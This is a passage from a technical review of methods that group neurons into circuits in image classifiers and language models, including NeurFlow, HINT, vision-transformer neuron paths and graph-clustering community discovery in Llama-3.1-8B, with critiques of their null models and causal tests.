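The weight of the edge between two groups is the sum of the weights of the edges between their members. Suppose two groups feed into the same later neuron. Group P has two neurons with weights of 0.30 and 0.20, so its edge to that neuron has a weight of 0.50. Group Q has five neurons with weights of 0.08 each, so its edge has a weight of 0.40.

| Group | Weights | Sum | Average |
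|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.08 five times | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| P without its weaker neuron | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

P has a heavier edge than Q on both measures, slightly by the sum and about three to one by the average. If the clustering had put the 0.20 neuron elsewhere, the measures would disagree, with Q heavier by the sum (0.40 to 0.30) and P heavier by the average (0.30 to 0.08).

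Cao and colleagues chose the sum because they consider two groups more closely related when the connections between them are more numerous or stronger. They compared the sum with the average on 500 random groups of 1 to 50 neurons, checking how well each tracked the change in a target neuron's top patches when they removed the group. This test favors the sum, because removing 50 neurons usually has a larger effect than removing one, and an average doesn't reflect group size. The sum is the right measure if an edge is meant to show the effect of removing the whole group. However, clustering settings that produce larger groups will also produce heavier edges. A larger receiving group can also make an edge heavier, since five neurons can receive five times as much weight as one.

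The weights keep their signs, so they can cancel. A group whose two neurons have weights of 0.30 and −0.25 gets an edge of 0.05 and looks unimportant. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) report similar cancellation in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron fired strongly on images of a 3 but contributed little to the output for "3". They divided its contribution among the 16,384 routes through the next two layers and found that many routes had strong positive or negative effects, which nearly cancelled.

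The main test of NeurFlow's weights does not address this problem, because it added up absolute scores, whereas the graph's edges are signed sums. In that test, sets of neurons with higher total scores changed a target's top patches more.

### How well the selected neurons hold up

Most of the experiments test the selected neurons. In one, Cao and colleagues took 50 target neurons per layer and compared each neuron's core set with 100 random sets of the same size, for sizes of 10, 30 and 50. On average, removing the core set displaced more of the target's top patches than removing a random set in every layer they tested, and the few random sets that did better did so by very little. The experiment can't establish Cao and colleagues' claim that the core sets are near-optimal, because random sets consist mostly of neurons with little influence on the target, and almost any informative score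 would select a better set.

Ranking neurons by the size of their connection weights is a harder baseline to beat. Integrated gradients beat it by about four of the 50 patches in ResNet50 and by less than one in GoogLeNet.

Another experiment measured classification accuracy on 50 classes after masking either the core neurons or all the others. These two tests resemble completeness and faithfulness, respectively, with accuracy as the metric. Masking the core neurons in GoogLeNet's layer 5a cut accuracy almost to zero, while masking the same number of random neurons there had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones. These results were unstable when $\tau$ was 4 or 8, but raising $\tau$ from 20 to 24 made almost no difference.

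Cao and colleagues also added 50% more neurons to the core sets to see if they had missed any. This had almost no effect on ResNet50. In GoogLeNet, it improved accuracy only in the most severe keep-only test, by 25% at one layer. These results suggest that the core sets contain most of what the class needs, but the circuits may still be large because the sets can grow quickly in earlier layers.

Keep-only tests have another weakness. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that a reduced network can reproduce an output without using the neurons that originally produced it. They designed a pruning procedure to find such cases and ran it on VGG-16, an older image classifier. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent in the full network on the same image and became active only after other neurons were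 removed. For a published pruning method, run from its best starting point, the figure was still about 8%. NeurFlow is less exposed to this problem because a neuron that is silent on a patch scores zero for that patch. However, some of the neurons it keeps may still be silent on a particular test image and become active when the others are masked.

Khakzar and colleagues proposed NeuronMCT, which selects neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient. Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow's selections with those of NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022).

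NeuCEPT searches without gradients for the smallest set of neurons in a layer that contains all the layer's information about the output, which statisticians call a Markov blanket. An exact search is impractical, so Vu and colleagues use knockoffs. These are synthetic copies of the neurons' activations that preserve their correlations but carry no extra information about the output. A neuron counts as critical only if it is more informative than its copy, which limits the share of neurons selected wrongly.

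The table shows how far the three methods agreed, as F1 scores averaged over layers and 10 classes.

| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Each method selected the same number of neurons, so F1 is the fraction of selected neurons that two methods had in common. Cao and colleagues take the overlap with NeuronMCT as evidence that NeurFlow finds neurons that matter to the output, even though it scores them against neurons in the next layer. But both scores use gradients, so it isn't surprising that they agree with each other more than with a statistical method. Some overlap is also due to chance, since two random sets of 256 neurons from a layer of 1,024 would share a quarter of their members on average.

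### Debugging the "bee" class

Cao and colleagues used the neuron groups to study why ResNet50 mistakes other images for bees. Kim and colleagues had already noticed, from keywords in image captions, that the network seemed to associate bees with flower petals. This correlation doesn't show that petals cause the mistake, so Cao and colleagues looked for the responsible neurons. Using NeurFlow, they found three groups in a late layer, one each for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

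They measured how strongly an image $v$ activates a group $G$ with a geometric mean:

$$M(v, G) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G} \log \frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max \phi_s}\right)$$

Here $\phi_s(v)$ is the activation of neuron $s$, and $\max \phi_s$ is its highest activation on the dataset. Two neurons that both reach 0.9 of their maximum give a score of 0.9. If one reaches only 0.01 of its maximum, the score falls to 0.095, so one weakly active neuron is enough to keep the group's score low. To limit this, Cao and colleagues used only the five neurons nearest the centre of each group.

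Most of the images wrongly classified as bees scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. Masking the neurons in these groups changed the prediction from "bee" to another class, while masking random neurons had a negligible effect. Cao and colleagues then looked for the images where masking a group lowered the "bee" output most, and these images contained petals or green backgrounds. This is better evidence for the labels than the top patches, because it selects images by the group's effect rather than its activation, although they judged the match by eye.

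The random neurons were also a weak control, because NeurFlow had chosen every neuron in these groups for its influence on the "bee" output. Masking those neurons was always likely to have a larger effect than masking random ones. A fairer control would mask the same number of core neurons from other groups.

Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment for three classes with neurons selected by NeuCEPT. For bald eagles and great white sharks, masking NeuCEPT's groups did not affect the predictions, while masking NeurFlow's smaller groups changed them substantially. For bees, masking either method's groups changed the prediction, and both methods found images that fitted their groups. Cao and colleagues used NeurFlow's clustering procedure to group both sets of neurons, so the comparison is evidence about which neurons to select but not about how to group them.

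### What the experiments leave open

The NeurFlow paper does not compare its groups with random regroupings of the same neurons, even in the appendices. Such a test would keep the selected neurons and the group sizes but shuffle which neurons belong together. If masking a shuffled group also picked out images of petals, the clustering would add nothing to the selection. Shilov and colleagues used this kind of shuffled baseline for language models.

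This gap is serious because the grouping is NeurFlow's main novelty. The experiments with random sets, accuracy and overlap use pooled sets of neurons, and the tests of edge weights use random combinations. All of these results would be the same if NeurFlow had assigned its neurons to groups at random, and only the case studies depend on the groups.

NeurFlow also relies on strong activations, a limitation Cao and colleagues acknowledge. It uses the top 50 of 2,500 patches, or 2%. Varying that number from 30 to 190 changed at most two of the 16 core neurons on average, but even 190 is less than 8% of the patches, and a neuron may do something different at moderate activations. Vu and colleagues found critical neurons with low average activations, which a search for the most active neurons would miss.

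An alternative is to describe neurons by their effects on the network's output across all images. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this for ResNet-50, using integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel in selected blocks contributes to the top prediction for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The resulting table of channels by images includes weak and negative contributions. One could also use it to group channels that contribute together.

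Both networks used with NeurFlow are convolutional. Cao and colleagues outline how one might adapt the method to other architectures, starting by deciding what counts as a neuron, but they did not try it. The later *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) also uses ResNet50 but builds its circuits around a single image. NeurFlow uses similarity to form its nodes and influence to weight its edges. Kwon and colleagues use both to connect neurons, checking whether the later neuron depends on the earlier one and whether the two respond to related content. Their method produces many small circuits for each image, 20 in one example, while NeurFlow produces one graph per class.

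### Starting from named concepts

NeurFlow finds groups first and names them afterwards. For an earlier method, *HINT* (2022), Wang, Lee and Qi started with named concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and looked for the neurons responsible for each. WordNet arranges its concepts in a hierarchy, so a husky is also a canine, a mammal and an animal.

HINT first uses gradients to find the positions in a layer's feature maps that matter most for a concept. It then trains a linear classifier to distinguish these positions from those belonging to other concepts or to the background. The classifier's input is the activation of every neuron at one position.

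HINT bases a neuron's score on its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It draws a random subset of the other neurons and measures how much the classifier's output changes when the neuron is added. Each time, it randomises the activations of the neurons left out and retrains the classifier. Averaging over many subsets credits neurons that are useful only in combination with others, which masking one neuron at a time can miss.

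Each concept's group consists of its ten highest-scoring neurons, and the groups overlap. In one layer of VGG19, neuron 445 scored highest for animals, vertebrates, mammals and carnivores, although the network was trained only on specific labels such as "husky". Neuron 199 was in the groups for both birds and cars, and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

The cutoff of ten is arbitrary. In a layer of Inception v3 with 768 neurons, 711 scored above zero for "animal".

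Wang and colleagues tested the groups by locating birds in photographs. They trained an "animal" classifier on the highest-scoring neurons in a layer, drew a box around the area it highlighted, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. They also ran the test with random neurons.

| Neurons used | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Inception v3 |
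|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| Random 10% | 56.2% | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Top 80% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| Random 80% | 61.5% | 76.5% | 53.0% |

In ResNet50, the choice of neurons mattered a great deal when the classifier used only a tenth of them, but in VGG16, a random tenth did nearly as well as the best tenth. Information about animals is evidently spread widely through the VGG16 layer, so a neuron's membership in the "animal" group is less informative there.

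HINT measures which concepts a new classifier can predict from a group of neurons, but the network may not use those concepts itself. It has no edges between groups and does not measure a group's effect on the output. It can't find a concept that is missing from its hierarchy. For example, it would have missed the green backgrounds that misled ResNet50 about bees, because "green background" is not an ImageNet category or a parent of one.

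### Neuron paths in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for influential MLP neurons in these models. When they scored neurons individually, the highest-scoring ones were in nearly opposite layers in two models with the same architecture but different pretraining. They therefore selected one neuron from every layer and scored the selection as a whole. The result is a chain through the network, with no groups within a layer and no weights on its links.

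Their joint attribution score scales all the chosen neurons up from zero at the same time. If neuron $n$ has a normal activation of $\bar w_n$ and $F$ is the probability of the correct class, the score for $N$ neurons is

$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w_1, \ldots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

The score multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the neurons, whereas integrated gradients along a joint path would multiply it only by that neuron's own gradient. A very active neuron can therefore raise the score without affecting the output. For example, suppose $F = 2w_1$ and the two neurons have activations of 1 and 3. Removing both neurons lowers $F$ by 2, but the score is $(1 + 3) \times (2 + 0) = 8$. In the largest model, the average score was 1.0086, which is larger than any possible change in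 a probability.

The search is greedy. It picks the best neuron in the first layer, then the neuron in the second layer that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on, without revising earlier choices.

Despite the odd formula, the paths do contain influential neurons. Wang and colleagues set the neurons on each image's path to zero and compared the change in accuracy with that for two other methods: taking the most active neuron in each layer, and influence patterns, which follows gradients from the input. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

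| Neurons removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Influence pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Most active | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |

A path in ViT-B-16 has only 12 of the model's 36,864 neurons, so even a 2.4-point fall in accuracy is substantial. Doubling the activations on the path instead raised accuracy by 2.0 to 7.3 points. This gain has no direct practical use, because the method needs the correct answer to find the path. Knowing the correct answer also gives the method an advantage over simply choosing the most active neurons.

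The advantage almost disappeared in a pruning experiment. Wang and colleagues chose five neurons per layer for each class, using 40 of its images, and set all the other MLP neurons to zero. Accuracy on the remaining images was 54.1%, compared with 53.2% when they kept the most active neurons instead. Both figures overstate how well the pruned networks classify, because each network was tested only on images from the class it had been pruned for. A network that tended to predict "bee" for any image would score well when tested only on bees.

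Wang and colleagues also counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths for a class's 50 images, then compared the counts between classes. For three randomly chosen classes, the other classes with the most similar counts tended to be similar in meaning too. The counts are based on the neurons' influence on the output, so one could use them to group neurons that the network uses for the same images, even if their top patches look nothing alike.

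## Grouping neurons that are used together in language models

To find neurons that a model uses together, one can record which neurons matter on each input and look for sets that keep appearing together. Grouping neurons is then a graph-clustering problem, where each neuron is a node and each edge's weight measures how closely two neurons are associated. An algorithm divides the graph into communities that are densely connected inside and sparsely connected to each other.

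In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) built a graph of this kind for small image classifiers. For each class, they selected the neurons in a layer with the highest average activation. They connected each pair of neurons according to the share of the class's images on which both were more active than their own average. The graph's modularity, a measure of how cleanly it divides into communities, was closely related to the classifier's training accuracy.

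### Modularity and the choice of similarity

Modularity compares the weight inside communities with the weight one would expect by chance:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of $i$'s edges, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the expected weight between them under the null model, a graph that is random except that each neuron keeps its total edge weight. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is normally 1, and raising it produces more communities.

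For example, two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges in all. Each triangle contains three edges, and the null model predicts 1.75, so treating each triangle as a community gives $Q = 2 \times (3 - 1.75)/7 \approx 0.36$. Putting all six nodes in one community gives $Q = 0$, because the null model then predicts all seven edges.

The grouping depends on how one measures similarity between neurons. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared eight measures on 249 small networks that classify handwritten digits. The "upstream" measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activations. The "downstream" measures compare how neurons affect the output, for example by its gradient with respect to each neuron.

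The upstream measures largely agreed with one another on how to group neurons, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream measures agreed little with the downstream ones. This disagreement already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The four-neuron network near the start of this reference shows how it can arise, because covariance would join A and B while a downstream measure would join C and D. Likewise, NeurFlow's groups could correctly contain neurons that respond alike and still be the wrong groups for explaining which neurons work together.

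High modularity does not necessarily indicate useful specialisation. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised modularity more than either of the other two training penalties they tried. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near copies of one another. They had expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons.

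### A search for rare-token clusters

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, looked for clusters among the neurons that GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M use to predict rare tokens. Liu measured the influence of each neuron in the final MLP layer by replacing its activation with its average and recording the change in loss. On rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons, which Liu calls plateau neurons, had more influence than the trend across the other neurons would predict.

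Liu then built separate graphs for excitatory and inhibitory plateau neurons from the correlations between their activations in 1,000 contexts, dropping correlations weaker than 0.1. The Louvain clustering algorithm divided each graph into communities. The table compares the resulting modularity with that of random groups of the same size.

| Model | Excitatory plateau neurons | Inhibitory plateau neurons | Random neurons |
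|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

None of the differences from the random groups was statistically significant. Liu concludes that the plateau neurons are distributed across the layer and do not form modules, but this test can't establish that. Each graph contained only the neurons in one group, so its modularity shows whether the group splits into smaller clusters. If all the plateau neurons were strongly correlated with one another, they would form a single tight cluster, and the modularity would be close to zero. Correlated activation is also an upstream measure, so the test could miss neurons that promote the same rare tokens but don't activate together.

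### Null models and the lessons of network neuroscience

Correlations are particularly easy to misread as communities. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Correlation graphs therefore contain triangles automatically, and a null model designed for ordinary graphs does not account for this. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) warns that the results of maximising modularity depend heavily on the null model.

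*Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) compared null models on five data sets and found that the choice of null model can affect whether modularity is significant. One null model gave significant modularity for all five data sets, even after the researchers replaced the real correlations with those of a random model that preserves only general properties such as each node's total correlation. With a different null model, the modularity of the real correlations was not significant in any of the five.

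Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, review the same problem across fields from genetics to finance. They describe co-occurrence, the number of times two things appear together, as an unnormalised form of correlation, and most of their warnings apply to it too. They warn that thresholding, the common practice of keeping only edges above some value, causes multiple problems. They also warn about reproducibility, noting that psychologists who built graphs of symptoms from questionnaires often got different graphs from different samples of people.

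Neuroscientists have worked on these problems for two decades, because they often build graphs from correlations between brain regions. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that interpretability researchers should adopt neuroscientists' methods as well as their vocabulary. Because researchers can derive many different graphs from the same transformer, the paper calls for a "graph contract" that states what the nodes are, how signed or directed effects become edges, which prompts define the graph, which null model the graph has to beat, and what behaviour it should predict. Without these details, a finding of modularity may mostly reflect the preprocessing.

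*Null models in network neuroscience* describes null models ranging from liberal ones, which preserve few properties of the real graph, to conservative ones, which preserve many. A liberal null model for a transformer might preserve only the number of edges. Compared with that null model, a real graph whose edges mostly join neurons in the same layer will look highly modular, but its communities may just be the layers. *A Path Already Walked* recommends preserving the number of edges, each node's number of connections and the order of the layers.

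Neuroscientists do not always meet this standard themselves. According to *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, their most commonly used null models preserve the number of edges each node has but not the total weight of those edges. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* criticises the field for testing many speculative models against weak null models, which can confound key results.

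*A Path Already Walked* lists eight hypotheses and the result that would count against each, but it reports no experiments on transformers. The modularity hypothesis is that communities match functions researchers have labelled independently, such as copying or refusal. It fails if the match is no better than random.

Deng and Jin (2026), in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, apply neuroscience tools to two small Gemma 3 models. They link transcoder features that are active together and report that the resulting graphs resemble cortical networks in four ways, including having modular communities. By the standard of *A Path Already Walked*, this resemblance would be useful if it predicted something about the models' behaviour that a count of components could not.

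### From ten million prompts to a graph

Shilov and colleagues applied graph clustering to Llama-3.1-8B on a much larger scale and called their method neuron community discovery. They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about 470,000 prompts aimed at behaviours such as grammar in other languages, code and quiz answers.

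For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the final token with the gradient score described earlier. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, 150 per prompt in total. They left out the last two layers because scores in those layers were spread over more neurons. With 14,336 neurons in a layer, the average neuron is among its layer's top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts.

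They then counted how many prompts each pair of neurons had in common. Raw counts favour popular neurons, which coincide often even if they have nothing to do with each other. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted each count into a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two neurons' separate frequencies would predict. A simple version is

$$E = \frac{f_a f_b}{N} \qquad z = \frac{n_{ab} - E}{\sqrt{E}}$$

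where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the numbers of prompts that use each neuron, $N$ is the total number of prompts, $n_{ab}$ is the number that use both, and $E$ is the number expected by chance. The square root of $E$ approximates the spread of a chance count. The examples in the table are illustrative and not taken from Llama.

| Prompts using $a$ | Prompts using $b$ | Expected together | Observed together | $z$ |
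|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 120 | 22.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,500 | 1.6 |
| 3,500 | 3,500 | 1.2 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 9.2 |

The pair in the second row coincides over 800 times as often as the pair in the first, but its z-score is far lower because nearly all of its coincidences are due to chance. Shilov and colleagues kept an edge only if the z-score was at least 8 and the neurons coincided on at least five prompts. The pair in the third row would qualify. They needed the minimum count because three coincidences between rare neurons are enough for a high z-score, as the fourth row shows.

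This null model is liberal because it preserves only how often the model uses each neuron. Two neurons that both matter in mathematical text will be used together more often than the null model predicts, even if they do unrelated jobs there. Masuda and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where two genes may appear linked only because both respond to temperature and the samples come from warm and cold places. A more conservative null model for neurons would calculate the expected count separately for each type of text, or for each final token.

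The limit of five neurons per layer also affects the counts. If the selection were random, two neurons in the same layer would be selected together about 20% less often than the formula predicts, because selecting one leaves only four places for the other. This doesn't apply to neurons in different layers, so edges between layers have a slight advantage.

### Leiden clustering at six resolutions

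Finding the partition with the highest modularity is infeasible for large graphs, so researchers use approximate algorithms. Louvain, the algorithm Liu used, starts with every node in its own community and moves nodes one at a time to the community that increases modularity most. When no move increases it further, the algorithm turns each community into a single node and repeats the process.

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that Louvain can produce communities whose parts aren't connected. This happens when a node that links two halves of a community moves to another one. Louvain may keep the halves together, and once it has merged them into one node, it cannot split them. In the paper's experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step before merging, which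 can split a community into smaller parts, and it guarantees that every community is connected. If the graph links neurons that are used together, a chain of those links then connects any two neurons in a group.

Shilov and colleagues used Leiden but did not maximise modularity. Maximising modularity tends to miss small communities in large graphs. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) illustrates the problem with a ring of tightly connected clusters, each joined to the next by one edge. If each cluster has five nodes, maximising modularity separates the clusters in a ring of 20 clusters but merges neighbouring ones in a ring of 30. This would be a particular problem for groups of six or ten neurons in a graph with up to 430,080 nodes.

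The alternative they propose, the Constant Potts Model, replaces the null model with a constant:

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right]$$

Here $e_c$ is the total edge weight inside community $c$, and $\binom{n_c}{2}$ is the number of pairs among its $n_c$ nodes. A community adds to the score only if its average weight per pair, counting missing edges as zero, is greater than $\gamma$. So whether two clusters in the ring merge depends on their size, not on the number of clusters. The objective no longer corrects for popular nodes, but the z-scores already do.

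Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with the resolution $\gamma$ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The simple z-score formula shows roughly what these values mean. For two equally rare neurons, $z \approx s\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the share of the prompts using one neuron that also use the other, and $N$ is the total number of prompts. With ten million prompts, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 3,162, so a resolution of 32 corresponds to an average overlap of about 1%, 256 to about 8%, and 1,024 to about 32%. These percentages depend on the size of the dataset. With only one million prompts, no z-score could exceed 1,000, so a resolution of 1,024 would leave every neuron on its own.

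No single resolution worked for every behaviour. The best one, 256, produced groups that passed the causal tests described below on 5.7% of held-out prompts. Pooling the groups from all six resolutions raised this to 10.3%, and using 14 resolutions raised it only to 10.4%. Shilov and colleagues chose the six using the same held-out prompts, but repeating the choice on the training prompts gave the same set.

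Finally, after clustering, they removed 17 "always on" neurons from the communities and discarded communities with more than 128 neurons. The "always on" neurons were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

### Three causal tests

Neurons that are used together don't necessarily do anything as a unit, so Shilov and colleagues tested each candidate group by setting neurons to zero at the final token. For a community $C$ and a set $S$ of the layers that contain its neurons, they measured the KL divergence between the model's normal next-token predictions and its predictions after each of three interventions.

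| Test | Neurons removed from the layers in $S$ | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community's own neurons | KL of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | KL of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | KL of at least 0.7 |

If the model starts out certain of the next token, the KL divergence reaches the 0.7 threshold when that token's probability falls from 100% to about 50%, and the 0.2 threshold when it falls to about 82%.

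Layer necessity requires that removing the MLP neurons in the chosen layers harms the prediction. Without this requirement, any group would seem sufficient when those MLPs contribute nothing to the prediction, because removing all their neurons would not change it. The always-on neurons remain active in both tests, so the results reflect only what a community adds to those neurons.

Necessity and sufficiency resemble completeness and faithfulness, but they apply only to the MLPs in $S$. All attention heads and other MLPs work normally. A group can therefore pass all three tests without being a circuit for the whole prediction.

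### The "an + vowel" group

One of the communities makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with "an". To check whether the community also matters whenever "an" appears, Shilov and colleagues sampled another 8,000 prompts ending with "an". They focused on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

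| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers are enough to preserve most predictions. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but removing the group changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The model could still complete some text without the group, including common expressions such as "to give you an example".

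Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly all the other neurons in their layers. The six may work partly by overriding other neurons in these layers that promote words that would fit after "a".

Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They switched off all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. Losing any one of the six made almost no difference, but the other combinations show that the neurons are not equally important.

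| Neurons kept, by layer | Average KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 alone | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the most effective on its own, but the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it, which Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 are enough to preserve the prediction, but the other four preserve much of it without them. Disrupting the prediction reliably requires removing the backups too, so the necessity test favours groups that include them. A smaller group could pass if sufficiency were the only test.

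Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A graph that draws each community as a single node would hide this difference, so the subset results are worth recording with the node.

### What the other groups do

The table gives some of the other communities, with the model's top prediction before and after removing each one.

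| Function | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Detect plural "-s" | 9 | 7 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
| Copy a name from the text | 7 | 4 | "should check the" | Delta | location |
| Multiply or divide | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Hold back the word "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

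An eight-neuron community for addition covers layers 18 and 19, which fits the earlier finding of 28 addition neurons in layer 18.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the 5,281 communities that had passed the tests on at least ten prompts at a resolution of 256. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42% of the communities, and suppressing particular tokens accounted for another 20%. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts they covered, because each grammatical rule applies often. Retrieval and computation accounted for 4% of the communities and 3% of the prompts.

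Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be wrong or too broad. Still, the general pattern suggests that the method is best at finding groups that control short, frequent word choices. The researchers speculate that a model may dedicate a few neurons to a function that is common and needs a precise answer. The pattern may also partly reflect how the method searches, because it discovers common behaviours more easily.

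### How much 10.3% coverage explains

The main result is that at least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of held-out prompts. For comparison, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. In the smaller run used to compare scores, the shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%.

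The gap shows that the clustering adds something to the selection of neurons, but 3% is not negligible. Some shuffled groups may pass because they contain one neuron powerful on its own, like the layer 23 neuron in the copying group.

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt "explained" if a community accounts for the MLP contribution of a single layer. Coverage falls as the requirements become stricter.

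| Maximum community size | Layers that one community must account for | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Even a community that accounts for 12 layers leaves the other 20 layers and all the attention heads unexplained. The 10.3% is therefore the share of prompts that the method partly explains, not the share of the model's computation that it explains.

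The search over layers also raises the pass rate. Shilov and colleagues test every unbroken run in a community's list of layers, and a prompt counts as a pass if any run passes. A community with neurons in six layers has 21 runs, and one with neurons in 15 layers has 120. If each of 21 runs had an independent 1% chance of passing by accident, at least one would pass 19% of the time. Real runs overlap, so their results are not independent and the increase is smaller. However, each prompt gets more chances to pass from other communities and resolutions.

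The search can also hide failures. Suppose a community has neurons in three layers. Across all three, the KL divergence is 2.0 for necessity and 0.5 for sufficiency. The community fails because keeping it does not preserve the prediction. In the first two layers alone, the values are 0.9 and 0.15. If those layers also pass the layer-necessity test, the prompt counts as explained even though the whole community fails.

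The shuffled groups went through the same search, so the gap between them and the real groups is still good evidence that the communities are not arbitrary. The absolute figure of 10.3% is harder to interpret. A stricter experiment would choose the layers for each community on one set of prompts and test the community on another.

Small groups of neurons could explain more than the figure indicates. Communities changed with the data and the resolution, and a behaviour that was rare in the ten million prompts may have had too few coincidences to form a group. Because symptom graphs have reproduced poorly, it would also be useful to run the method on two separate samples and count how many communities appear in both.

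### From groups to relations between groups

The scores and the interventions cover only the final token of each prompt. In "2+5=", the model may use some neurons to process the 2 and the 5 before others combine them at the equals sign, but the method can find only the neurons at the equals sign, so it is not yet suitable for tracing a computation from the beginning of a prompt to the end.

Leiden also assigns each neuron to only one community at a given resolution. If a model uses the same neuron for plural nouns and plural verbs, Leiden has to leave it out of one group or merge the two. Pooling six resolutions allows a neuron to appear in several candidate groups, but each partition still has the restriction. NeurFlow avoids it by allowing groups to overlap. The restriction is not inherent in graph clustering, since network researchers have versions of modularity that allow overlapping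 communities. Mostafa and Mondal describe some of them.

The edges have no direction, which is a greater obstacle for someone who wants a graph of groups. If A and B often matter on the same prompts, A may activate B, B may activate A, or both may respond to something earlier. Masuda and colleagues make the same point about symmetric similarity measures in general. The method also uses the edges mainly to form the communities, and does not produce a second graph showing how one community affects another.

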